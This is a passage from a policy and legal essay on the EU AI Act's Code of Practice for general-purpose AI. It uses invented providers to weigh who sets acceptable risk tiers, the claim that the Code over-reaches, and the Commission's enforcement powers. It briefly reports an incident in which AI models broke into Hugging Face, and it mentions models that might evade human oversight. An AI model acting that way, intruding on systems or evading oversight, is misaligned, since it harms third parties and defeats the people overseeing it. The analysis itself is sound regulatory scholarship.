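Suppose criminals use Birch's model to shut down a group of hospitals, and patients die. Birch could say that the model was below its 70% tier, that it had applied a safety margin, and that the AI Office had held its unredacted Framework for months. The AI Office could reply that Birch had chosen the tier and that, according to Samwald and colleagues, following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The independent experts who wrote the Code could say that they had never set a level. They also signed confidentiality declarations that restrict what they may disclose about the drafting until July 2030.

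All these answers could be true. Martino Lena argues that when value judgements are not recognisable as value judgements, outsiders have "no basis for attributing responsibility when something goes wrong". An investigator could establish who ran the hacking test and who approved the release, but might find no record of anyone deciding that the remaining danger to hospitals was worth accepting.

Defenders would answer that Birch is responsible. The Code requires Birch to justify its tiers and to assign responsibility for managing the risk, so it cannot claim that the AI Office chose 70%. If the Commission had set the tier at 70%, Birch might have a better excuse, because it could say that it had obeyed the rules, and much of the blame would move to the Commission.

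This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would be responsible under the Code, but it does not fully answer the critics. Defenders focus on who must answer for a model, and the Code is fairly clear that the provider must. Critics also want to know who decided how much danger the public should accept. They want a public body to share responsibility for the level of risk because the public can hold that body to account, and the Code does not give any public body that decision.

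### What critics would change

One proposal is to require outside assessment of every model before release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on possible safeguards. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The survey measured expert opinion, not how well audits work. The Code already requires external evaluators in most cases, so the proposal would mainly remove its exemptions. Defenders of the Code would object that qualified evaluators are scarce and that retesting models much like older ones would waste their time.

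More assessors would have little effect on which tiers are chosen. As Martino Lena points out, outside experts still grade a model against standards the provider has set. An auditor could confirm that Birch's model scored 38% and that its margin was reasonable, and still have no mandate to say that 70% was too high.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the AI Office, of the points where a provider must make a value judgement. It could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. One entry might cover how to count refusals in a capability test. Every provider would have to place each of its decisions in the taxonomy and state the principle behind it. The AI Office could then see which companies made similar choices and question the outliers.

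This would fit into a revised Code with little disruption, and a first version could draw on documents that are already public. Defenders could object that providers must already record their key decisions and that a longer form might produce more boilerplate than explanation. The taxonomy would still improve on the present rules by specifying which decisions providers should explain. But it would not limit the risk, because Birch could disclose exactly why it chose 70% and still keep the tier.

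Public limits would address the critics' main complaint. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it applies to. A statistical test would then establish an upper bound on an AI system's true failure rate, without requiring access to its inner workings. The authority would make the value judgement, and engineers would check whether the system met the limit.

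Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system. The method would be much harder to apply to the risks in the Code, because the test measures failures from random variations in a system's inputs and does not cover deliberate attacks. It would also need a very large number of samples for rare events. Part of the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average may be from the true value. With this formula, about 18,400 samples are needed to be 95% confident that the error is at most one percentage point, and about 1.84 million for a tenth of a percentage point.

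Koessler and colleagues suggest a more flexible arrangement, in which companies would use risk thresholds to help set their capability limits, then rely mainly on those limits when deciding whether to release a model. If the Commission set the threshold, Alder and Birch could still have different tiers, provided differences in their customers or safeguards justified them. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would treat the threshold as one consideration among several.

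Defenders can reply that comparing a loose estimate with a precise public figure would give false reassurance. Martino Lena, although a critic, also thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would need considerable expertise to check companies' estimates and might have to make their own. But public bodies would bring legitimacy and their own knowledge of attackers. The AI Office could begin without a new Code, because the recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act.

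## The case that the Code asks more than the law allows

If the AI Office used guidance to set a public limit, it would face the opposite objection, that the Code already demands things Parliament and the Council never enacted. Legislators wrote one short duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Experts appointed by the AI Office turned it into a long list of requirements for risk tiers, forecasts, outside evaluators and six-monthly reports, and neither Parliament nor the Council voted on the result. A company may decline to sign, but it must then persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission will compare those methods with the Code. On this view, the Code's rules in effect apply even to companies that refuse to sign.

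The history of codes of practice is a little awkward for this argument. Negotiators added them to the Act in the final talks, apparently after France, Germany and Italy asked in November 2023 for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of untested statutory rules. Those governments wanted codes because they expected them to be lighter than legislation. Opponents of the Code can answer that companies ended up with rules as detailed as legislation that no legislature had voted on.

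### Who refused, and why

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, eight days after the Commission published it. Kroet reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not list the measures. According to Kroet, Kaplan had already said in February that Meta would not sign, citing problems with the draft at that time. That draft contained percentage targets and referred to AI Office guidance on unacceptable risk. The chairs removed both before July and Meta still refused, so its main objection was probably to something else.

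Kaplan is partly right about uncertainty. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could keep every commitment and still breach the Act. But a company that doesn't sign faces even more uncertainty. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign give up the legal certainty signatories receive.

xAI's position is more revealing. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions clearly an over-reach. In other words, xAI accepted the chapter that contains the risk tiers and complained of over-reach mainly about copyright.

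Other companies objected to the burden or the timing more than to the Code's legal basis. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed the Code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that a group of European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the Act and that the Commission declined. Mistral then signed the Code.

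In April 2025 the US mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter opposing the draft Code, but the Commission went ahead with the Code. The letter is not public, so *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star, relies on unnamed people for its contents. They said the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole Act until it had dealt with American concerns.

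In September 2026, Meta was still not on the list of signatories, and xAI was still listed for only one chapter. Meta does not seem to object in principle to signing an EU code, since it was among nearly 200 organisations that signed the one on AI-generated content in July, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026).

The US government has meanwhile taken up voluntary oversight at home. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google already did. In September, the heads of several companies signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the pledge has no legal force, whereas the EU can fine the same companies. These steps don't amount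 to accepting the Code, since an administration that dislikes binding rules could consistently support the pledge and oppose the Code.

### Risk tiers

Whether the Code exceeds the Act depends on the measure. Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, but a provider cannot assess a risk without judging how large it is. Article 56 calls for measures proportionate to the risks, which also requires telling larger risks from smaller ones. The Act therefore implies some kind of risk scale.

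Capability tiers are a reasonable way to do what the Act requires, but not the only one. A provider could instead estimate the yearly probability and cost of a cyberattack directly, and add safeguards as the estimate rose. It would have no tiers, and so no forecast of when its model would reach the next one. If the estimates were sound, it would be hard to argue that the provider had failed to "assess and mitigate".

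### Not proceeding when the risk is unacceptable

The Code forbids a provider from releasing a model if the remaining risk does not meet the provider's own criteria, whereas Article 55 does not expressly forbid release once the provider has reduced the risk.

For releases, this seems a fair reading of the Act. A company that has judged the remaining risk unacceptable can hardly claim to have finished mitigating it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Act also allows the Commission to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so legislators evidently thought that some models should not be on the market. And because the provider chose the criteria, the rule only requires it to follow its own judgement.

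Measure 4.2 also stops the provider from developing the model further or using it in-house. This goes further than withdrawal and recall, which concern models on the market. Whether it follows from the Act depends on how far the Act covers models before release.

### Assessing risks during development

Opponents of the Code can point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models still in research or development. A company could therefore argue that it has no duty to assess a model in training.

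Other parts of the Act, however, fairly easily support a duty to assess risks during development when the company intends to sell the model. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and recital 114 refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle. A company that knows it is developing a model with systemic risk must also inform the Commission, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. An assessment on release day would also come too late to prevent someone from stealing the weights before the model went on sale.

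A model that the company never intends to sell is a harder case, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover it. She cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a model used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role. The incident is a good reason to want the law to cover internal models, but it doesn't show whether the current text does.

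### External evaluators

The over-reach argument is most convincing on outside testing. The Code makes external evaluation the normal rule, whereas Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which treats the two as alternatives. Article 92 explicitly lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, which suggests that legislators left external evaluation out of Article 55 on purpose.

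External evaluation may well be good policy, but it seems to add to what Article 55 requires. Defenders of the Code can reply that independent testing has become part of the state of the art. That argument is possible but strained, because a protocol normally specifies how to run a test without specifying who runs it.

A voluntary code can lawfully recommend more than the legal minimum, but the Commission has not relied on that defence. Instead, it maintains in its Q&A that the Code creates no new obligations, extends no existing ones and stays within the Act's scope. This accurately describes the Code's legal force. A signatory that skipped an external evaluation would break a commitment, but the Commission could fine it only for infringing the Act or obstructing the Commission's requests. However, the Commission's position understates what the Code asks signatories to do.

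### What a provider outside the Code has to show

A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission (2025) explained in its guidelines on the general-purpose AI rules what it expects of such providers and how it will treat signatories.

| | Signatory | Provider outside the Code |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By reporting its own measures and explaining why they satisfy the Act |
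| What the Commission concentrates on | Whether the provider keeps its commitments | Whether the provider's own measures are adequate |
| Requests for information and model access | No increase announced | Possibly more, throughout the model's lifecycle |
| If the Commission imposes a fine | Commitments it has carried out may reduce the amount | No credit for commitments under the Code |

The Commission justifies the additional requests by saying that the AI Office will know less about how these providers comply, which is a sensible enough reason. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the alternative route was "much less straightforward".

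The guidelines suggest a "gap analysis", in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code, as an example of a suitable explanation. This is the best evidence that the Code binds in practice, because a company that rejected the Code for exceeding the Act would have to list every point where it did less than the Code and defend each one. The company could try another method, but MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reports that the Commission regards the Code as the benchmark for demonstrating compliance.

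Suppose a third invented company, Cedar, has not signed. It estimates its cyber risk in euros and has no tiers. All its testing is done by an internal team that reports to the head of audit. Cedar would have to explain in its gap analysis why each arrangement controls the risk adequately. The AI Office could ask for the test records or for access to the model. If it found that the testers had used outdated methods, it could conclude that Cedar had infringed Article 55. If its only complaint was that Cedar had hired no outside evaluator, Cedar would have a strong defence, because Article 55 does not require an outside evaluator. The AI Office would exceed the law if it treated every gap as an infringement, but it has not done so in any public case.

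The evidence so far does not suggest that the Commission has singled out companies that refused to sign. In August 2026 it sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The September list of signatories had only 22 companies, including xAI, so at least nine recipients had probably not signed. The requests followed hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have signed, and from Meta, which has not. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so signing does not spare a company from scrutiny.

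These were only the first few months of enforcement. Christoph expects that if the AI Office visibly treats the two groups differently, more providers will have a reason to sign, and Meta will have to choose between joining and accepting heavier scrutiny.

### How free a company is to stay out or leave

The simplest reply to the over-reach argument is that nobody has to sign the Code. According to the European Commission, a signatory can also withdraw at any time. The Commission accepts signatures for a single chapter, as it did with xAI. It noted in its 2025 guidelines that it could give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal legal act, but it has endorsed this one only as a voluntary tool.

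Companies do have these freedoms, but leaving the Code is less attractive than it sounds. A company that withdrew would still have all four duties and would immediately have to take the alternative route. It would also draw attention to itself, and the AI Office would already have its Framework and Model Reports. Meta's refusal shows that a large company can stay out, but it is weaker evidence that smaller ones can, because they have fewer lawyers to build and defend a system of their own.

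The pressure to sign also comes partly from the Act. Parliament and the Council decided that a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must prove its methods adequate. They also told the Commission to take code commitments into account when it sets fines, as the European Commission's *Article 101* shows. A company that objects to these rules is objecting to a decision by the legislators, not by the experts who wrote the Code.

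### Too strict and too weak

Meta and the US government complained that the Code went too far, but others worried that it would be too weak. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from US technology companies and the Trump administration. Kroet reported that in April the campaigners who accused industry of privileged access also complained that civil society groups had mostly been limited to "emoji-based upvoting" of questions in workshops.

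Both criticisms can be right, because the Code is demanding about procedure but permissive about the level of risk. Birch must do a great deal of testing and reporting, some of which Article 55 does not clearly require, but it can still set its tier at 70%. The Code can also require more than the Act on one subject and less on another. The members of Parliament who protested about fundamental rights thought the draft fell short of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and a company could agree with them while still objecting to compulsory outside testing.

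However, the two sides cannot both be right about the same measure, and they want incompatible remedies. A public limit on risk would address the complaint that the Code is too weak, but it would strengthen Meta's argument that the Code goes beyond the law, because Article 55 contains no such limit.

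## Who has the final word on whether a risk is acceptable

The provider decides first whether a risk is acceptable. If the Commission disagrees, it can press the provider, under threat of a fine, to add safeguards or take the model off the market, and the EU courts can review the Commission's actions. National regulators cannot step in, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, according to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission does not need a public limit on risk to act against a particular model, but it has much less power to replace every provider's risk tiers with its own threshold.

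### What the Commission has to show

Birch, the second company in the invented example, set its cyber tier at 70%. Its model came to 53% with the safety margin included, so Birch released it without additional safeguards. The AI Office might read Birch's Framework and think 70% is far too lax. The table shows what the Commission must establish before it uses each of its powers.

| Power | Legal test | Must it show a breach? | Must it show a risk? |
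|---|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | None | No | No |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | No | No |
| Evaluation of compliance (Article 92) | The information already gathered is insufficient | No | No |
| Evaluation of systemic risk (Article 92) | The purpose is to investigate systemic risks at EU level | No | No |
| Request for safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk | No | Yes, as a substantiated concern |
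| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Fine for infringing the Act (Article 101) | The provider acted intentionally or negligently | Yes | No |
| Fine for refusing information, access or a measure (Article 101) | The provider acted intentionally or negligently | Only the refusal | No |

The Act never expressly requires the Commission to show both a breach and a risk.

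### Questions and documents

The AI Office would normally begin by talking to Birch. The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if dialogue is not enough. The Office could ask why Birch chose 70% and what a model that scores 60% could do to a hospital. Birch might then lower the tier, but it has no duty to.

If the answers are vague, the Commission can formally request information under Article 91 of the Act. It may ask for the documentation Birch has drawn up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This would include Birch's risk model and its records of how it chose its tier, because the tier is part of how Birch claims to meet Article 55. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Birch's lawyers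 may reply on its behalf, but Birch remains responsible if the reply is misleading.

Documents could give the Commission evidence of a breach where it would otherwise have only a difference of opinion with Birch. If they showed that Birch's own risk modelling implied a lower tier was needed, the Commission could argue that Birch had disregarded it. That would be much easier to prove than the claim that 70% is too high in the abstract.

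A scientific panel of independent experts can also start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the facts, but need not allege that the provider has broken the law. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, if it substantiates the request and the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

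### Testing the model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. Member states on the Board can object, but they cannot veto the evaluation. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry it out, and may request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

The Office can evaluate a model to assess compliance only if its information requests haven't produced enough information. It doesn't need to request information first if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. According to Birch, evaluations for these two purposes could lead to quite different findings.

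Suppose the Commission's experts repeat Birch's 200 hacking tasks with better tools, and the model solves 67% of them instead of 38%. Adding the 5 points that Birch allows for later improvements gives 72%, so the model has reached the 70% tier that Birch set, without the safeguards that Birch promised. The Commission could then build a case on Birch's poor testing without having to argue about whether 70% was the right tier.

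Suppose the experts get 48%, exactly what Birch's margin allowed for, but also find that the model can shut down a replica of a hospital's network. Birch has tested properly and followed its own rule, but the finding still shows a danger, and the Commission has to decide whether that danger is serious enough to intervene.

### Safeguards, withdrawal and binding commitments

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. In the hospital case, the Commission could ask Birch to check customers' identities and monitor for criminal use, as if the model had reached the tier. It would not have to prove that Birch had infringed the Act or that 70% was an inappropriate tier. This is the clearest legal basis for overruling a provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Although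 the Act uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The test does not specify how much risk is too much. Models are placed in the systemic-risk class because their capabilities could cause large-scale harm, so nearly all of them will raise some concern about systemic risk. The test therefore depends largely on the word "serious", which the Act does not define for this purpose. The Commission would have to decide what level of danger to hospitals justified intervention, with no more guidance from the Act than Birch had.

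Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the representatives that non-EU providers must appoint. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission cannot use this power to tell Birch to adopt a stricter tier. The omission may be an oversight, but legislators left it in place when they amended the Act in 2026.

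Christoph describes the Commission's powers as escalating from information to evaluation and then to measures. The Commission does need an evaluation before it can request safeguards, but Article 93 sets no such condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission have a model withdrawn on weaker evidence than it needs to request a safeguard such as identity checks.

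The EU courts would probably not accept that result. The principle of proportionality requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. Legislators also present withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing providers' obligations, in a recital reproduced on the legal website Springlex. The Commission would be wise to have proof of a breach or a serious danger, and a reason why safeguards would not be enough, before it has Birch's model withdrawn.

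Birch may prefer to settle. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure, and Birch can then offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation without a finding that it broke the rules. Such a settlement could protect hospitals quickly, but it would not determine whether 70% was an acceptable tier, so other providers would learn little from it.

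The AI Office gained more detailed powers in 2026 over the AI systems it supervises, which include most products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, seal its records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it cooperates. With an annual turnover of €20 billion, Birch could owe about €2.7 million a day. The Office can also reopen a case if a company breaks a binding commitment or obtained it with misleading information. The articles on models contain no equivalent provisions on inspections, daily penalties or reopening a case, although Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when it explains how to calculate a fine.

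### Fines

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Birch, with its €20 billion turnover, could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access to a model, but the European Commission's text of Article 101 contains no such ceiling.

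To fine Birch for its tier, the Commission would have to prove that Birch infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. In practice, it would have to show that no competent provider could have thought a tier set at 70% was adequate for assessing and mitigating the risk. The Act sets no figure to compare with Birch's, and Birch would call its own experts. Evidence that Birch had contradicted its own analysis would greatly help the Commission.

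The Commission would have an easier case if Birch rejected a valid request for identity checks, because it could fine Birch for the refusal alone. The argument would then be about whether the evaluation justified the request, and the Commission would not need to prove that Birch's original tier infringed Article 55.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Birch its preliminary findings and hear its response. It must also consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The Act also gives Birch procedural rights before other measures, taken from the EU's general rules on product inspections. Under those rules, a company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent.

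### Review by the EU courts

Birch would have two months to challenge a fine or a formal measure at the General Court, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over the amount of a fine, so they may cancel, reduce or increase it. They could annul a withdrawal measure if they found it unlawful, but they could not replace it with a milder one.

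Judges usually leave the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusion. A court could therefore reject a finding about Birch's model because the experts had tested it badly, but it would be very unlikely to rule that the right tier was 60%. Starting a case does not suspend the measure, so Birch would have to keep a withdrawn model off the market unless a judge ordered otherwise.

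The courts therefore have the final word on what Article 55 means, and the Commission makes the final administrative decision on whether a particular danger calls for action. But a case is much more likely to reach the courts because the Commission was too strict than because it was too lenient. Birch can sue over a measure addressed to it, but a hospital that fears Birch's model would struggle to sue the Commission for not acting, since the Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Companies that build on a model have a formal right under the Act to complain about its provider, but the general public does not. Critics of the Code have a good point here, because a risk tier that is too lax may never come before a judge.

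### What the endorsement of August 2025 decided

Birch might argue that the Commission had already accepted its approach when it endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025 in opinion C(2025) 5361. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by a civil society project, reports that the Commission found the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that the AI Board made a separate assessment.

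The opinion endorsed the Code's method, under which each provider sets its own tiers, so the Commission could hardly claim that Birch infringed the Act merely by choosing its own tier. Birch cannot rely on the endorsement for much more, since the Commission approved no company's tiers and did not decide whether any signatory complies with the law.

The endorsement was also provisional in some respects. According to CADE, the Commission accepted the Code's lack of formal performance indicators because it considered the reporting commitments adequate "for current implementation". It also left itself free to reassess the Code later, and would have an obvious reason to do so if the risk tiers proved lax.

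A company or campaign group that disagreed with the opinion could not easily have it annulled. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the courts review acts of the Commission "other than recommendations and opinions". They look at an act's substance and not just its title, so an "opinion" that imposed binding duties would be open to challenge, but this one imposes none. In 2018, the Court of Justice dismissed a similar challenge by Belgium to a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding.

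The endorsement does have a legal consequence, because it lets signatories rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while companies that refuse to sign have to find another way. A court might see that as a change in those companies' legal position, but it seems more likely to hold that their duties come from the Act and were the same before the endorsement. In any case, the two-month period for a direct challenge ran out in 2025.

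An indirect challenge is still possible. A national court can ask the Court of Justice whether a non-binding EU act is valid. France's highest administrative court did this with guidelines from the European Banking Authority, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2021. The question could arise for the code if victims of a cyberattack sued Birch and Birch argued in its defence that it had followed an officially endorsed code.

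### Whether following the Code creates a presumption of compliance

Commentators disagree about how much following the Code protects a company. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* says signatories get a "presumption of conformity" once the Code is officially judged adequate. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* uses the same term and explains that regulators will assume a company complies if it follows the Code.

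This is wrong as a statement of law. Article 55(2) and recital 117 of the original Act reserve the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, and the recitals to the Omnibus expressly rule it out for codes.

If Birch had followed a harmonised standard, it would be presumed to have complied, and the Commission would have to show otherwise. Since Birch has followed a code instead, the Commission treats its adherence as one piece of evidence and weighs it with everything else it knows about the model.

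The difference may be small in day-to-day supervision, because the European Commission trusts signatories more and concentrates on whether they keep to the Code. AI Frontiers therefore describes regulators' likely behaviour better than the law. But the Commission can change its policy towards signatories if it gives reasons, whereas it could not withdraw a presumption that legislators had written into the Act.

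A presumption would help Birch less than one might expect. The Code requires Birch's tier to be appropriate, so the Commission could reply that 70% was inappropriate and that Birch had therefore never followed the Code. A presumption is most valuable when a rule is precise enough for a company to show that it has complied, and Measure 4.1 lacks that precision, unlike a standard that prescribes the strength of a steel cable.

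### What the Digital Omnibus changed in Article 56

Published versions of Article 56 differ on who assesses a code and whether the Commission can still give it "general validity". Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* has the 2024 wording, under which the AI Office and the Board both assessed a code. The Commission could then approve it by implementing act and give it general validity within the EU. The *Article 56* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu prints the new and old wording of paragraph 6 one after the other, so a reader could easily think both apply. *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, on another website, has only the amended wording.

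EU legislators replaced all of paragraph 6, including the sentence on general validity, with effect from 27 July 2026. Only the Commission now assesses a code, and the Board advises it. Since the AI Office is legally part of the Commission, the change mainly affects the member states. They assessed the present Code through the Board but will only advise on its successor. The Commission could endorse a revised Code against their advice if it gave good reasons.

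Nobody settled what "general validity" meant. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests a comparison with German labour law, where the state can extend an agreement between unions and employers to a whole industry. On that reading, the Commission could have made Meta follow the Code even without Meta's signature. The article also considers a narrower reading, modelled on data-protection law, in which a code would be valid across the EU. Even the broader reading would not have produced a common risk limit, because it would have required every provider to set risk tiers without specifying where to set them.

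Legislators explained that the Commission does not need a formal act to approve codes because their legal effect is so limited. This also resolved an ambiguity in the original Act. Article 55 referred to an "approved" code, but Article 56 used "approve" only for the formal act, so somebody could have argued that the Code, which never received such approval, did not count. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, providers can rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate. Recital 117 and older guidance still refer to general validity, but the Commission no longer has the power to grant it.

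### What could replace providers' own tiers

The quickest option is guidance from the AI Office, because guidance would not need a vote or new signatures. The Office could explain, for instance, that a cyber tier is not normally appropriate if models well below it can already help unskilled attackers disrupt a hospital.

Guidance would not bind Birch, and a court could find that it went beyond Article 55, but it would still put pressure on Birch to justify its tier. The guidance would also restrict the Commission, because EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or explain why it has not. If the guidance turned out to be too lenient, providers could hold the Commission to it.

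The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, and a revised version could contain firmer limits. Existing signatories could refuse to sign it, but the Commission could reassess the old version and find it inadequate. A company that stayed with the old version could then no longer rely on it in the same way and would have to defend its own measures.

A harmonised standard would supersede the Code and carry more legal weight, because complying with it creates a presumption of conformity, which complying with a code does not. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that the Commission would first have to request such a standard and the European standards bodies would have to deliver it. In the Omnibus, legislators told the Commission to request further standards without undue delay, but only for high-risk AI systems, not for systemic risks from general-purpose models.

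A standard might also leave the decision to providers. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires each manufacturer to define its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not prescribe a level. The EU has adopted a version of it as a harmonised standard. A similar standard for AI models would give companies more legal protection than they have now, and Alder and Birch could still choose different tiers.

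Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" for the duties of model providers if standardisation fails, for example because the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard or miss the deadline. Providers that follow the specifications are presumed to comply with those duties. Others must show that their own solutions are at least equivalent. The Commission cannot adopt such specifications yet, because it must first request a standard.

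Article 56 also lets the Commission set binding common rules if a code is late or inadequate. The Commission endorsed the Code one day before the deadline of 2 August 2025, so neither condition applies now. The deadline seems to apply only to completing a code. If so, the Commission could find the Code inadequate in 2027 and replace it with common rules. Legislators removed the power to grant general validity but kept the power to set common rules. A committee of member-state representatives would vote on those rules, which would give national governments more control than they have over the Code.

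It is less clear that common rules could include a maximum level of risk. They may cover how providers assess and manage systemic risks, and a limit could be part of that. However, the Commission can use implementing acts only to work out the details of a law. In 2012, the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders, holding that only the legislature can make essential political choices. If critics of the Code are right that acceptable risk is a political choice, the Commission may not be able to make that choice for everyone by implementing act.

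The Act also lets the Commission change certain provisions by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission can use this power to change the compute threshold in Article 51, but not to add a risk limit to the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Parliament and the Council could add one by amending the Act. That would take longer than issuing guidance, but it would answer Meta's complaint that the rules go beyond what legislators enacted.

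## What risk tiers providers have set and how they have applied them

Neither the legislators nor the Commission has set a limit on systemic risk, so the only risk tiers in force are those that providers have written, some of which are public. The Code seldom requires signatories to publish even a summary of their Frameworks, so outsiders rely on companies' voluntary safety policies and on documents published partly to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

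### Which documents serve as Frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy with two thresholds, High and Critical. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. When OpenAI announced the summary, it said the voluntary policy was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The two documents define serious harm differently. In the voluntary policy, it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The summary also covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Yet the upper tiers for cyber and biological risk are nearly the same in both. A tier designed for disasters with thousands of victims may be too high to cover an attack that kills 60 people, and OpenAI does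 not explain in the summary why the same tiers suit both purposes.

The summary also has a narrower scope than the Code. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The Code's Measure 4.2 applies to all development and use. The voluntary policy fills part of this gap by requiring safeguards for a model at the Critical level even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

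Anthropic likewise separates legal compliance from its voluntary policy. In December 2025 it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. News coverage is usually about changes to the voluntary policy, which do not necessarily change what Anthropic has promised the AI Office.

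Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code with the published policies of five companies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Both are general company policies, so the Frameworks that Google and xAI give the AI Office may differ. Meta also has a published policy, although it refused to sign the Code. The comparison lists no published policy for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

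### Four companies' criteria for cyber offence

The four signatories' published criteria for cyber offence do not measure the same thing.

| Company | Published criterion | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tiers of capability | Preset scores on tests, then expert testing and an overall judgement | More safeguards at the middle tier; a conditional halt to development at the top |
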